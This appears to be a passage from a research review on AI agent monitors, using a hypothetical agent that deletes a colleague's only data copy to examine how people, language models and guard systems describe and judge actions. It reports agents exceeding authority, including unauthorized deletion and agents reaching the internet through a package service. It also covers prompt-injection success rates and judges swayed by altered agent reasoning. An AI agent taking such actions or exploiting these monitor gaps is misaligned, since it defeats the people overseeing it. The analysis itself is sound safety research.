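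All three tests also depend on the earlier steps, so a monitor that receives only one tool call at a time cannot apply them. Even when a monitor can see every step, the tests are limited because courts may combine the steps that people took but generally refuse to invent steps that never happened. If an agent copied the directory to another disk and then deleted the original, a monitor could describe the whole sequence as moving the files, but not as destroying them on the ground that the agent might have skipped the copy.

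## Experiments on how people describe and judge actions

A monitor that compares an action's descriptions with a list of prohibited types first describes the action and then judges it. Courts aim for the same order, establishing what a defendant did and intended before deciding guilt. Experiments suggest that people often mix the two steps, which matters because people write the monitors' policies and label many of the examples that developers use to train and test the monitors.

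### The chairman experiment

The best-known evidence comes from the philosopher Joshua Knobe's *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003). Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read one of two stories. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new plan will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants profit. The company carries out the plan, and it harms the environment. The second story is identical except that the plan helps the environment.

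The chairman knows about the side effect in both stories and is equally indifferent to it. Yet 82% of the people who read the first story said he intentionally harmed the environment, while only 23% of those who read the second said he intentionally helped it. Another 42 people read about a lieutenant who orders a squad up a hill without caring what happens to the soldiers. In one version, the order moves the soldiers into the line of fire, and 77% of readers said he put them there intentionally. In the other, it moves them out of danger, and 30% said he did so intentionally.

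Knobe also asked how much blame or praise each man deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. The averages were 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise, and people who gave more of either were more likely to call the side effect intentional.

The informed variant of the disk case resembles the first chairman story, because the agent knew about the loss but was pursuing something else. Suppose instead that the note had said the directory was cluttering the colleague's searches, and the agent deleted it only to free space. Few people would say the agent intentionally helped the colleague, although it knew just as much about the side effect. The word "intentionally" therefore seems to convey how bad the result was as well as the agent's state of mind.

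Knobe's samples were small, but Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, found the same result in a random sample of 2,295 people from the German population. Of those who read the harmful version of the chairman story, 90.5% said the chairman acted intentionally, compared with 7.5% of those who read the helpful version. This gap was wider than in nearly all earlier studies. Its size varied with gender, migration background and whether the respondent held a managerial job, but not with personality traits.

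The effect may not appear in every story or population. An Iranian study, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* ("Measuring the replicability of the Knobe effect"), tested eight harmful and eight helpful scenarios on 416 university students and found the asymmetry in none of them. Only 26 students read each scenario, but that is enough to detect a gap as large as the German one. The scenarios or the students probably explain the difference, so a monitor's designer shouldn't assume that labellers everywhere will show the German pattern.

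### Why people answer this way

Knobe's explanation is that people's moral view of a side effect influences whether they count it as intentional. *Assessing the Knobe Effect in Autistic and Non Autistic* says this is still the leading explanation, though there is no consensus. One argument for Knobe's explanation is that the asymmetry persists when researchers replace "intend" with other verbs, such as "decide" or "oppose".

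Fred Adams and Annie Steadman accept the survey results but question what people's use of the word "intentionally" reveals, as Knobe acknowledges in a reply to them. Saying that the chairman did not intentionally harm the environment may sound like excusing him, so people may say "intentionally" just to express blame. In 2021 Lindauer and Southwood presented a study in which the effect seemed to disappear, as this account would predict, but three follow-up studies indicated that the disappearance was an artefact of the experiment.

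*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain behaviour, discusses a norm-based account by the psychologists Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo. People are expected to avoid damaging the environment, so a chairman who goes ahead with a harmful plan reveals something about his priorities. Going ahead with a helpful plan reveals very little, because almost anyone would have done so. If this is right, people are making a sensible inference about his mind, using the moral norm as part of their evidence.

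These accounts affect labelling differently. If people say "intentionally" only to express blame, giving them a separate place to record blame might solve the problem. If they infer an agent's attitudes from the norms it breaks, their labels contain real information about the agent, provided they know which norms apply. If evaluation is part of the concept, no instruction will make "intentionally" a neutral label. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues think that almost certainly no single explanation fits everyone, so it would be rash to design a labelling scheme around one of them.

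### How people decide what the goal was

The legal scholar John Mikhail defends something closer to the two-step order. He claims that people unconsciously parse an action into a structure like an act tree, then apply moral rules to that structure. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* explains the comparison with language behind his theory of universal moral grammar. An inborn ability to parse actions would help children learn the morality of their culture, just as an inborn grammar is supposed to help them learn whichever language they hear.

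Mikhail and the psychologists Sydney Levine and Alan Leslie tested the first part of this claim by asking people about the wording of descriptions of trolley cases. The answers largely matched the act trees the researchers had drawn, though some results surprised them. But a tree also has to show which effect was the goal, and the physical events do not determine that. If Hank throws a switch that diverts a train away from five people and towards one, the events fit either a plan to save the five or a plan to kill the one.

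Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), in *Presumed Innocent?*, studied how people choose between these plans. They recruited 180 adults online and analysed answers from the 169 who passed an attention check. One group learned nothing about Hank's intention, another learned that he meant to save the five, and a third learned that he meant to kill the one.

| What people read about Hank's intention | Said he acted to save the five | Called the act permissible |
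|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 72% |
| He meant to save the five | 98% | 78% |
| He meant to kill the one | 33% | 49% |

People who knew nothing about Hank's intention answered much like those who had read that it was good. Levine and colleagues conclude that people assume an actor intends the good effect of an action and not the bad one, unless they have evidence otherwise.

The numbers of people on the tracks might have provided that evidence, since someone who wanted deaths could have left the switch alone. Levine and colleagues therefore designed a second experiment in which throwing the switch saved one person and killed five. They interpret the full series of experiments, which included preschool children, as support for the presumption.

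The last column of the table supports Mikhail, because changing the stated plan changed the moral verdict on the same physical act. But the presumption of good intentions complicates his two-step order. To put saving the five on the main branch of the tree and the death on a side branch, people first have to recognize one effect as good and the other as bad. They have therefore already made an evaluation, even if they have not yet decided whether the act was permissible.

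This presumption seems to conflict with the chairman experiment, in which people readily called a bad side effect intentional, partly because the researchers asked different questions. Levine and colleagues asked why Hank threw the switch, while participants in the chairman experiment were asked whether the harm was intentional. Hardly anyone would say that the chairman approved the plan *in order to* harm the environment. Another difference is that the chairman says he doesn't care about harming the environment.

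*The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) shows that describing an actor's mental states can change how people judge an action. It reports seven experiments with short stories about humans and robots. When the stories described the actor's mental states, people held both humans and robots more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, and rated the humans' bad consequences as more intentional. When the researchers removed these descriptions and clarified the question about responsibility, the pattern reversed, and people attributed more intention and praise for good consequences, whether the actor was a human or a robot. The researchers suggest that people default to charitable explanations when a story doesn't mention a culpable state of mind.

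A log that contains only tool calls resembles the stories without mental descriptions. A labeller who sees only that log might describe the disk deletion as a clean-up that went wrong, while one who also reads "I don't care whose files these are" in the agent's reasoning might call it deliberate destruction. The remark is relevant evidence, but it should not change the labeller's answer about whether the command erased the only copy.

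These experiments measured judgments of intention and responsibility. They don't show how much wording affects judgments of foreseeability, the issue lawyers were arguing about when they described a boy's injuries as "burns" or "burns from an explosion".

### Judgments of cause

Moral judgments also affect how people use "caused", though it sounds more factual than "intentionally". In one story, a philosophy department lets its administrative assistants take pens from the receptionist's desk but expects professors to buy their own. In practice, both groups take them. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. She would have had one if either of them had not taken a pen. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not.

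Knobe and the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro use experiments like this to explain how courts decide proximate cause. Formalists think that courts find the cause as a matter of fact and then assign liability. Legal realists think that judges decide who should pay and then call that person's conduct the cause. Knobe and Shapiro propose a different order:

wrongness of the act → cause → liability

This is not circular, because judging that an act broke a norm is different from judging that someone should be held responsible for its results. The norm also need not be moral, since people treat an event as more of a cause when it is merely unusual. That is why they attribute a good mood to the sunshine and not to the oxygen in the air.

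Another experiment makes it harder to explain the pattern as a wish to blame somebody, because the outcome is not one that anyone needs to be blamed for. Sue buys the left half of a pair of bookends, and her husband Bill gets the right half from a friend. People consider Sue less of a cause of the couple owning the pair if Bill stole his half than if he bought it.

The effect can reverse when either of two acts would have been enough to cause the outcome. In one story, a boss tells Suzy to arrive at nine and tells Billy to stay away. Both arrive at nine and set off a motion detector that needs only one person to trigger it. People rate Billy as less of a cause when he broke the rule than when he was allowed to be there. If their ratings came from a desire to blame rule-breakers, they would rate him as more of a cause when he broke the rule.

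A formal model by Thomas Icard and colleagues predicts all these results. Let *n*(*C*) be how normal an event *C* seems, from 0 to 1. The more abnormal *C* is, the more readily people imagine its absence and ask whether it was necessary. The more normal it is, the more they ask whether it was sufficient:

strength of *C* = (1 − *n*(*C*)) × necessity of *C* + *n*(*C*) × sufficiency of *C*

When an outcome needs both *C* and another event *A*, the necessity of *C* is 1. *C* seems sufficient to the extent that people take *A* for granted, so its sufficiency can be set to *n*(*A*).

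The colleague's loss in the disk case required both the agent's deletion and the colleague's decision to keep the only copy in a scratch area. Suppose the machine's rules forbid deleting other people's files, so the deletion has a normality of 0.2, while keeping results in the scratch area is common and has a normality of 0.8. The deletion then has a causal strength of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the colleague's decision has a strength of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. If the rules instead allow anyone to clear the scratch area and forbid keeping the only copy of a file there, the values swap, and the colleague appears to have caused the loss even though the events are the same. A labeller's answer to "Did the agent cause the loss?" therefore depends partly on the machine's rules.

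Knobe and Shapiro expect the model to need serious revision. Applying it to courts also takes a further step, because people in the experiments rate causes on a scale, whereas a court must decide yes or no. Knobe and Shapiro suggest that when a harm needed both the defendant's act and another act, the other act counts as the cause instead if it was more abnormal. This fits decisions about a dangerous ditch that a city had failed to make safe. The city was liable when somebody carelessly forced a person into the ditch, but not when somebody pushed a person in on purpose. But Hart and Honoré's rule about voluntary acts gives the same answers, so these decisions are not evidence for one theory over the other.

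### Language models show some of the same patterns

Using a language model to label actions does not avoid the problem. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) tested small open models on 80 scenarios, half with harmful side effects and half with beneficial ones. Each model rated from 0 to 10 how intentionally the character had caused the effect. The researchers compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that developers had finetuned to follow instructions and suit human preferences. The table shows the average rating for harmful effects minus the average for beneficial ones.

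| Model | Gap before finetuning | Gap after finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier study, 22 people rated 20 of the same scenarios, and their ratings showed a gap of 3.15. The largest model's gap was nearly twice that, though the comparison is rough because the human sample was so small.

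Raimondi and colleagues conclude that finetuning introduces the bias. But the base models may have been bad at the task, since their averages stayed between 3.5 and 5.6 whatever the side effect. The proposed remedy, replacing the activity in one layer of a finetuned model with activity from its base version, cut the gap to between 0 and 0.03, but it could have removed the model's ability to understand the scenario along with its bias. The replacement lowered average scores on four standard tests by only about one percentage point, although Mistral's score on a truthfulness test dropped from 56% to 46%.

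A model can also agree with people's verdicts while describing the act differently. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) compared five models with two human samples. In their scenario, a physician discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models ranked the physician's character across these choices in broadly the same order as people did. Their average ratings for the four choices correlated with those of the first human sample at 0.90 to 0.95.

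The models' ratings of motives were less like people's. On a six-point scale, people rated a physician who reported the fraud as no more motivated by helping others than one who stayed silent (a difference of −0.01). Every model rated the physician who reported it as more motivated to help, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also rated that physician as more hostile towards colleagues, by 0.66 points, while the models' differences ranged from −0.38 to 0.49.

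A monitor might describe the same act as "leaking confidential records" or "reporting fraud". A developer who checked only that a model's verdicts matched people's would not notice that the model judged the leaker's motives more favourably than people did. That difference could change the verdict when motives matter more, such as when an agent sends company records to a journalist.

Other features of the question can also affect a model's answer. When researchers repeated experiments from the United States and China with GPT-4, it blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for identical accidents and considered them more of a cause, as the people in the original experiments had. A labelling model might similarly describe a deletion more harshly if an AI agent did it than if a person did. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that models tend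 to favour inaction in moral dilemmas and to answer "no" more often than "yes". It would therefore be sensible to ask a labelling model both whether to allow an action and whether to block it, and to check that the answers are consistent.

### Labels that already contain a verdict

A developer might train one model to describe actions and a second to judge those descriptions, hoping the second will catch the first one's mistakes. But if the first model has learned to include its labellers' disapproval in its descriptions, the second will count that disapproval again, as if it were a fact about the action. Agreement between the two models is then weak evidence that either is right.

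Asking labellers for more specific facts should help. In the pen story, people's answers differ from a purely physical account only on who "caused" the problem, since the story tells them that both people took a pen. Labellers could similarly record who made the files, whether another copy existed and whether the agent had opened the note. The experiments cannot show that such answers would be free of moral influence, because participants were given the facts in a story and did not have to extract them from a log.

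A developer could test for that influence by giving labellers pairs of logs in which the agent does and knows the same things, but the side effect is harmful in one log and helpful in the other. If the labellers' answers about what the agent knew differ, moral judgment is affecting the factual labels too.

Someone might reply that a description can be useful without being neutral. "Overdose" implies that a dose was too large, yet doctors can apply the word consistently and check it against a blood test. A policy against destroying people's work is also meant to express a value, and a monitor limited to neutral words could not apply it. The acts that D'Arcy listed as ones a description must not hide were also things that matter to people.

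This reply is right about the words in a policy, but it requires people to settle the values before the case arises. Doctors agree on roughly what counts as too much of a drug before they see the patient. A labeller has no such standard if they decide whether a deletion was "destruction" after learning that a colleague lost a year's work. They might have called the same command "tidying up" if nobody had complained. Knobe and Shapiro's order suggests that the monitor can first describe what the agent did, using a written norm such as a rule against deleting files that other people made, and then decide whether to block the action. That decision should not influence the description.

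## Controlled tests of AI monitors and of typed action records

A monitor that describes an action before judging it needs a vocabulary to describe it in. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that ordinary security software usually has one, because its policies are written in a formal language and typically cover a fixed list of actions, such as an operating system's calls for opening files. The semantic gap makes such a list hard to write for agents, which combine tools in ways nobody specified in advance.

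Sorting commands by name does not reliably separate safe actions from harmful ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at one time asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but ran a routine network test without asking. The test could also send data out, so "testing the network" and "leaking a secret key" could both describe the same command.

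The paper proposes translating a written policy *N* into a formal policy *P* that gives the same answer for every action *a* in every state *s* that the agent can reach:

*N* permits *a* in *s* ⇔ *P* permits *a* in *s*

The paper concedes that nobody can check this directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous. Someone must first define the terms that *N* leaves open, including what counts as sensitive. An AI model could instead interpret the written policy each time, but the paper considers this too unpredictable to be the only safeguard. Researchers have tested both approaches and several combinations of them.

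### One action or the whole trajectory

An AI model can judge a single action before it runs or a whole trajectory after it ends. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to do both, using safe and unsafe trajectories that share a history and diverge at one action. A program plans a task with a designated first unsafe action, and a simulator acts as the environment. The program then keeps everything before that action and regenerates the rest twice, once with the agent declining the risky action and once with it recognizing the risk and finishing the task safely. A separate harmless task uses the same tools, so that the monitor does not learn to treat a tool as dangerous in itself.

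In the disk case, the shared history would end with the listing of directory sizes. The agent would then delete the directory in the unsafe version, and stop or ask the colleague in the safe ones. A monitor trained on such sets has to use the deletion to tell the versions apart, because everything before it is the same.

The table shows the average accuracy of StepGuard and some of the models the researchers compared it with. TS-Guard is the monitor from *ToolSafe*, and StepGuard and AgentDoG started from the base model in the last row.

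| Model | Whole trajectories | Single actions |
|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 81.3% |
| TS-Guard | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| AgentDoG | 74.1% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (base model) | 70.5% | 79.3% |

StepGuard's figures for trajectories and single actions come from different benchmarks, three for trajectories and two for actions, so they are not evidence that single actions are easier to judge. Its accuracy on the two action benchmarks was 95.7% and 73.8%, a difference of 21.9 points, while the trajectory and action figures differ by only 1.8 points.

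Comparing models within a column is more informative. AgentDoG's extra training raised its accuracy on whole trajectories by 3.6 points over the base model but lowered its accuracy on single actions by 26.8 points, because it flagged too many safe actions as unsafe. In a separate breakdown, AgentDoG correctly classified 98.8% of unsafe examples but only 26.5% of safe ones, while the base model correctly classified 22.2% of unsafe examples and 98.9% of safe ones. A monitor that audits finished trajectories well therefore may not work as a gate for individual tool calls.

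StepGuard's training data may also underrepresent divided acts, because the program discards any plan that lacks a single identifiable unsafe action. If one agent moves the colleague's directory to a temporary folder and another later empties the folder, it may be impossible to say which action was the unsafe one, so the plan would tend to be discarded.

### Finding the action that went wrong

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, tested whether models can find the faulty action in a long trajectory. Their 596 trajectories average 24 steps, and nobody attacks the agent in any of them. The researchers made most of the unsafe ones by introducing one to three failures into a safe trajectory. Three annotators reviewed 1,147 synthetic candidates, and the researchers kept only those that all three accepted. This makes the labels more reliable but probably removes many cases where a description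 is disputable.

The annotators label a faulty step by how it went wrong, not by the harm it led to. They consider five issues in a fixed order:

1. whether the user authorized the action
2. whether the system could support it
3. whether the agent had evidence for its factual claims
4. whether it carried out the necessary checks
5. whether it kept track of what had already happened

Under the fixed order, an email that the user did not authorize is an authorization failure even if it also leaks private data. The order determines which description to use when several are true, but not what the user authorized. Deleting the directory is an authorization failure if "free some space" did not authorize it, and a procedural failure if it did, because the agent did not check with anyone first. Neither label records the colleague's loss, although Wang and colleagues considered consequences when choosing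 cases, excluding ordinary bugs that could not cause serious harm.

The next table gives F1 scores on the synthetic trajectories, where 100 is perfect. F1 falls when a model misses faults and when it reports faults that are not there. A step counts as found if the model's answer is within three steps of it.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the trajectory is unsafe | 80.3 | 91.0 |
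| Find the faulty steps | 59.4 | 89.6 |
| Find them and name which of the five failures occurred | 45.9 | 81.6 |
| Find them and name which of twelve subtypes occurred | 36.1 | 73.2 |

The people had trained alongside the annotators, so their scores are closer to an upper limit than to an untrained reviewer's. Even so, the model's score falls much faster than theirs as the task requires a more exact description. A correct verdict on a trajectory is weak evidence that a monitor has identified what the agent did wrong.

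Wang and colleagues also cut each unsafe trajectory just after its first faulty action and mixed these openings with an equal number of safe ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 80.3 to 64.4, which was the best score on the new set. Models tended to judge the openings safe. One likely reason is that later steps reveal consequences that a monitor cannot see at the moment of decision. The proportion of unsafe cases also fell from about three quarters to half, so the missing endings may not explain the whole drop.

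### When no single action looks wrong

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) studies violations that build up over several steps. In the paper's example, an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. The paper's monitor considers the steps together, as a court does when it applies the step-transaction doctrine. It tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool the agent has used, and whether the agent's actions are reversible. Twelve rules turn these values into one of five risk levels, the highest being "violated".

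The researchers then used recorded trajectories to estimate a table *P* of the probabilities of moving from one level to another in a single step. The chance that an agent at level *i* reaches a violation within *h* steps is

risk(*i*, *h*) = [*P*ʰ]ᵢ,violated

The monitor intervenes when this risk passes a threshold that depends on the category of task. On 72 test trajectories, it detected 94.7% of violations and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe trajectories. A language model that judged each step with no memory of earlier steps detected 52.6% and wrongly flagged 38.2%. Showing it the three most recent actions raised these rates to 57.9% and 47.1%.

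The task category alone could account for most of these results, so they are weaker evidence for tracking a whole trajectory than they appear. Across all 357 trajectories in the study, violations occurred in every research and communication task and 80% of data-handling tasks, but in only 3% to 4% of system administration and debugging tasks. A rule that ignored the actions and simply flagged every research and communication task and every data-handling task would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe trajectories (12%).

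The comparison with the language model is also not quite fair. The rules that define a violation rely mainly on tool names and file sensitivity. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that these rules cannot detect whether an agent removed private details before sending an email. A judge that correctly approved an email with those details removed would therefore be marked wrong.

Under the same rules, a violation occurs only if the agent has both accessed sensitive data and used the network irreversibly. The disk deletion involves no network access, so it is not a violation in either variant. A monitor could score perfectly on this test and still allow the agent to delete the colleague's results.

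### What a log of tool calls leaves out

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Sentinel*, gave a monitor information it could not get from an agent's visible actions. They collected 204 trajectories of agents operating a simulated Android phone, half of them unsafe. Half of the safe trajectories were corrected versions of unsafe ones, which tests whether a monitor overreacts to behaviour that only resembles a violation. The researchers recorded the screenshots and actions, along with a digital fingerprint of the phone's files at each step, based on details such as their size, owner and time of last change. If an agent alters a settings file without changing the screen, the fingerprint still changes.

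OS-Sentinel combines a rule-based checker, which looks for changed fingerprints and for sensitive words and number patterns, with a language model that judges the screenshots and actions. The system labels a trajectory unsafe if either part does. Adding the checker raised accuracy from 60.2% to 71.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but left it unchanged at 60.8% with GPT-4o.

The combined system, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 31.4 at locating the first unsafe step, and the model alone scored 24.6. This score gives partial credit for near misses, so it is not an accuracy rate. Both scores are low, which is consistent with HINTBench, where models also had difficulty finding faulty steps.

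A fingerprint shows that something changed but not what the change meant. Deleting an unwanted cache and deleting a colleague's results both change the fingerprint. A monitor for the disk case would need more specific facts, such as who made the files and whether a backup exists.

A log can also mislead when another program performs part of the action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident during internal training and evaluation in which OpenAI's agents reached the wider internet through a shared package service that they were supposed to use only for fetching software packages. A log of the agents' tool calls could show requests to an approved service, while the service made the unauthorized connections.

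Filling such gaps with the agent's own account is risky, because *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, can change a judge's verdict.

### A typed record of the disk deletion

Several recent systems translate each tool call into a typed record, a short form with fixed fields, and apply rules to the record instead of the raw command. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses four fields, which could be filled in for the disk deletion as follows.

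| Field | Meaning | Disk deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A label from a fixed list, whatever the tool is called | Delete files |
| Target | The thing the action affects | The 40-gigabyte directory |
| Expected effect | The visible change the action would cause | "Frees 40 gigabytes", "removes a directory" or "erases the only copy of a colleague's results" |
| Influencing resource | The item whose content most directly led the agent to propose the action | The listing of directory sizes |

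The first two fields are fairly easy to fill in, but the third, the expected effect, could hold several true descriptions. Qin and colleagues require an effect rather than the agent's stated intention, which rules out "helping the developer" but not "frees 40 gigabytes". The fourth field does not help either, because the note about the missing copy did not lead the agent to propose the deletion. In the informed variant, the most important fact can enter the record only through the expected effect.

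AIRGuard keeps a separate record of authority that lists who granted it, which capabilities and targets it covers, and when it expires. Only the user, a trusted policy or explicit consent can grant authority. A web page can give the agent information but cannot authorize it to do anything. An action proceeds routinely only if the authority record covers it. The system's risk estimate can make the response stricter but never more lenient.

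AIRGuard's verdict on the disk deletion depends largely on the recorded scope of the developer's request. If the request covers only named directories, the deletion is outside that scope and AIRGuard would ask or block in both variants. If it covers "the scratch area", the deletion is within the agent's authority and the verdict depends on the expected effect. Qin and colleagues do not specify in their method description whether a rule or a model writes that field.

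Their tests mostly involve attackers who plant instructions in material the agent reads or uses. On the AgentTrap benchmark, AIRGuard reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 36.3% to 5.5%, while the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 88% to 84%. On a second benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 7% to 1%, but the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 90% to 72%. Enforcement seems to matter more than the wording of the policy. Adding only the policy to GPT-5.4-mini's prompt reduced the attack success rate from 22% to 17%, while the full system reduced it to 4%.

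Qin and colleagues also examined the 17 AgentTrap attacks that still succeeded against two GPT models. In 11 of them, AIRGuard did not detect that the decisive action would enable the attack. It had both the call and the record, but allowed the call because its description looked ordinary.

### Who or what assigns the type

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) states where the values in a record come from. Ordinary code computes some of them, such as whether the task permits a tool. A language model supplies others by choosing from a fixed list, for example when it classifies where an argument came from. Logical rules combine these into further values. The language model never decides whether to allow the action.

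Before deployment, a language model drafts the policy and a theorem-proving program searches for a possible record *r* and verdict *v* that the policy accepts but a safety requirement forbids:

∃*r*, *v*: possible(*r*) ∧ policy(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬safe(*r*, *v*)

If such a pair exists, the policy has a gap and the researchers revise it. If the program proves that none exists, the policy meets the requirement for every possible record. But the proof does not cover whether the record describes the event correctly. If the model classifies the colleague's directory as temporary files, the policy will correctly apply the rule for temporary files, and the colleague's results will be deleted.

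ActGov stopped every attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, and let through at most 0.7% on AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks. The policies did not transfer well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used as the agent, completed 60% of harmless AgentDyn tasks under policies developed for AgentDyn, but 10% under policies developed for AgentDojo. The policies apparently stay safe on unfamiliar tasks by blocking most of them.

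Xiong, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *SecureGARD*, assign each call to a class of action that different tools can share, such as "send email". Each class has requirements, and the system compares them with facts it has verified during the task:

missing(*x*) = required(*x*) \ verified facts

An action is forbidden if it exceeds the agent's authority. Otherwise it is waiting if something it requires is missing, and ready if not. For example, sending a file requires a verified recipient. A claim in an incoming email that its own address has been verified does not count, so the agent has to look the person up in the contacts.

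The waiting verdict suits the disk case. If deleting another person's files required a verified backup, both variants would wait while the agent looked for one and found none. This works only if the system first assigns the deletion to the class "deleting another person's files". Xiong and colleagues call that step grounding, but when they describe it, they do not specify whether a rule or a model chooses the class.

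No attacks on SecureGARD succeeded in three benchmarks, but the typed judgements were not the main reason. The system also removes suspicious content from the material the agent reads. In 477 attacked runs on AgentDojo, it changed that material in 421, and the agent proposed an action that served the attacker in only 38. The typed check rejected or delayed such actions in 13 runs and let them through in 26, though none of those completed the attack. When the researchers removed the shared classes, the share of harmless tasks completed fell by 34 percentage points. The types may therefore have done more to keep the agent useful than to stop attacks.

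*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model only before deployment. The model reads a written policy once and turns each clause into a rule attached to particular tools. After that, the tool's name largely determines an action's type, and the rules use only facts from tool results and the user's messages, not the agent's own claims.

The model made many mistakes when attaching clauses to tools. It turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two needed for authentication. It also required the user's confirmation for eight tools that only read information. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 36.7% of the candidate rules for an airline's customer service and 13.2% of those for a shop's. Other errors appeared only when the researchers replayed recorded conversations. One rule refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool in runs where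 the agent had completed its task properly.

With the surviving rules in force, the share of state-changing calls that violated policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. These tests are closer to the disk case than most of the others, because the agents broke the rules without any attacker. But the 66.3% figure depends heavily on how one reads the airline's clause about user confirmation. Under a more permissive reading that allows confirmation for a batch of actions, 36.8% of the same calls violated the policy.

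### How far the results carry over

The table compares the four systems on one test each. The percentages show what happened without the system and then with it.

| System | What assigns the type | Test | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRGuard | Not specified in the description of the method | AgentTrap, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% → 5.5% | 88.0% → 84.0% |
| ActGov | Code for some values; a model choosing from a fixed list for others | AgentDyn, GPT-4o mini | 11.1% → 0.7% | 46.7% → 43.3% |
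| SecureGARD | A grounding step; rule or model not specified | AgentDyn, GPT-4o mini | 50.0% → 0% | 46.7% → 20.0% |
| NOMOS | A model that attaches rules to tools in advance | AgentDojo banking, Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |

The table cannot show which system is best. The ActGov and SecureGARD rows use the same benchmark and the same model, and without a defense the model completed 46.7% of harmless tasks in both papers. But 11.1% of attacks on the undefended model succeeded in one paper and 50.0% in the other, so the attacks or the selection of cases must have differed.

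The low attack rates are also weak evidence about cases like the disk deletion. Yu and colleagues found that seven of the nine attack goals in the banking test could be judged by whether the user had named the target of the action. A record can capture that in one factual field. Their rule allowed payments only to people the user had named or paid before. It blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill itself. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent the money to somebody the user had paid before, which the rule allowed.

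No comparable field is enough to decide the disk case. The developer did not name the directory, but she would not have named a harmless cache either, and deleting that would have been fine. Whether a deletion is acceptable here depends on who needed the files and whether another copy existed.

Attaching types to tools is also much harder for an agent with a shell. In customer service, a tool that changes a booking does little else, so its name is a reasonable first description of the act. A shell can list a directory, empty a cache or erase a year of results. A system therefore has to interpret the command and its circumstances before it can apply any rule, and even a perfectly verified policy won't catch a mistake in that step. Researchers could test the step by giving a system both variants of the disk deletion, plus a third in which a backup exists, and checking which effect it records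 for each.

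## Evidence from monitors in use on coding agents

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code and OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex are monitors already in everyday use that interpret a coding agent's shell commands. Both decide whether to approve the agent's riskier actions, which a person would otherwise do. In both, a language model reads a written policy and works out what each command would do, without relying on typed action records.

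Anthropic and OpenAI had both found that people did a poor job of reviewing agents' actions. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", a rule that permits almost anything. Auto mode is now the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or VS Code, according to the latest edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

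### Judging impact instead of wording

Anthropic instructs its monitor to judge an action's real-world impact, regardless of how the command is written. If the agent writes a program to a file and runs the file, the monitor judges the program. If a script assembles a shell command, the monitor judges the assembled command. When the agent joins commands with "&&", which runs each command only if the previous one succeeded, the monitor treats the chain as one action. If the agent in the disk case deleted the directory and restarted the build in one chain, the monitor could not approve the build without also approving the deletion.

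The monitor then compares the action with a list of block rules. The March version had more than twenty, covering acts such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security and interfering with other people's work. Exceptions allow harmless actions that a rule would otherwise block, such as installing software that the project already lists as a requirement. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorized until the user authorizes it.

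Anthropic now sorts these rules into four tiers. Let *H* mean that a hard rule covers the action, *S* that a soft rule covers it, *A* that an exception applies, and *U* that the user directly and specifically asked for this exact action. Then:

block ⇔ *H* ∨ (*S* ∧ ¬*A* ∧ ¬*U*)

The only built-in hard rule forbids sending data such as code or secrets outside the trusted environment, and no user request can lift it. The other block rules are soft. A developer's own exception can override an organization's soft rules, so an organization that wants to forbid something absolutely has to write a hard rule or block the command before it reaches the monitor.

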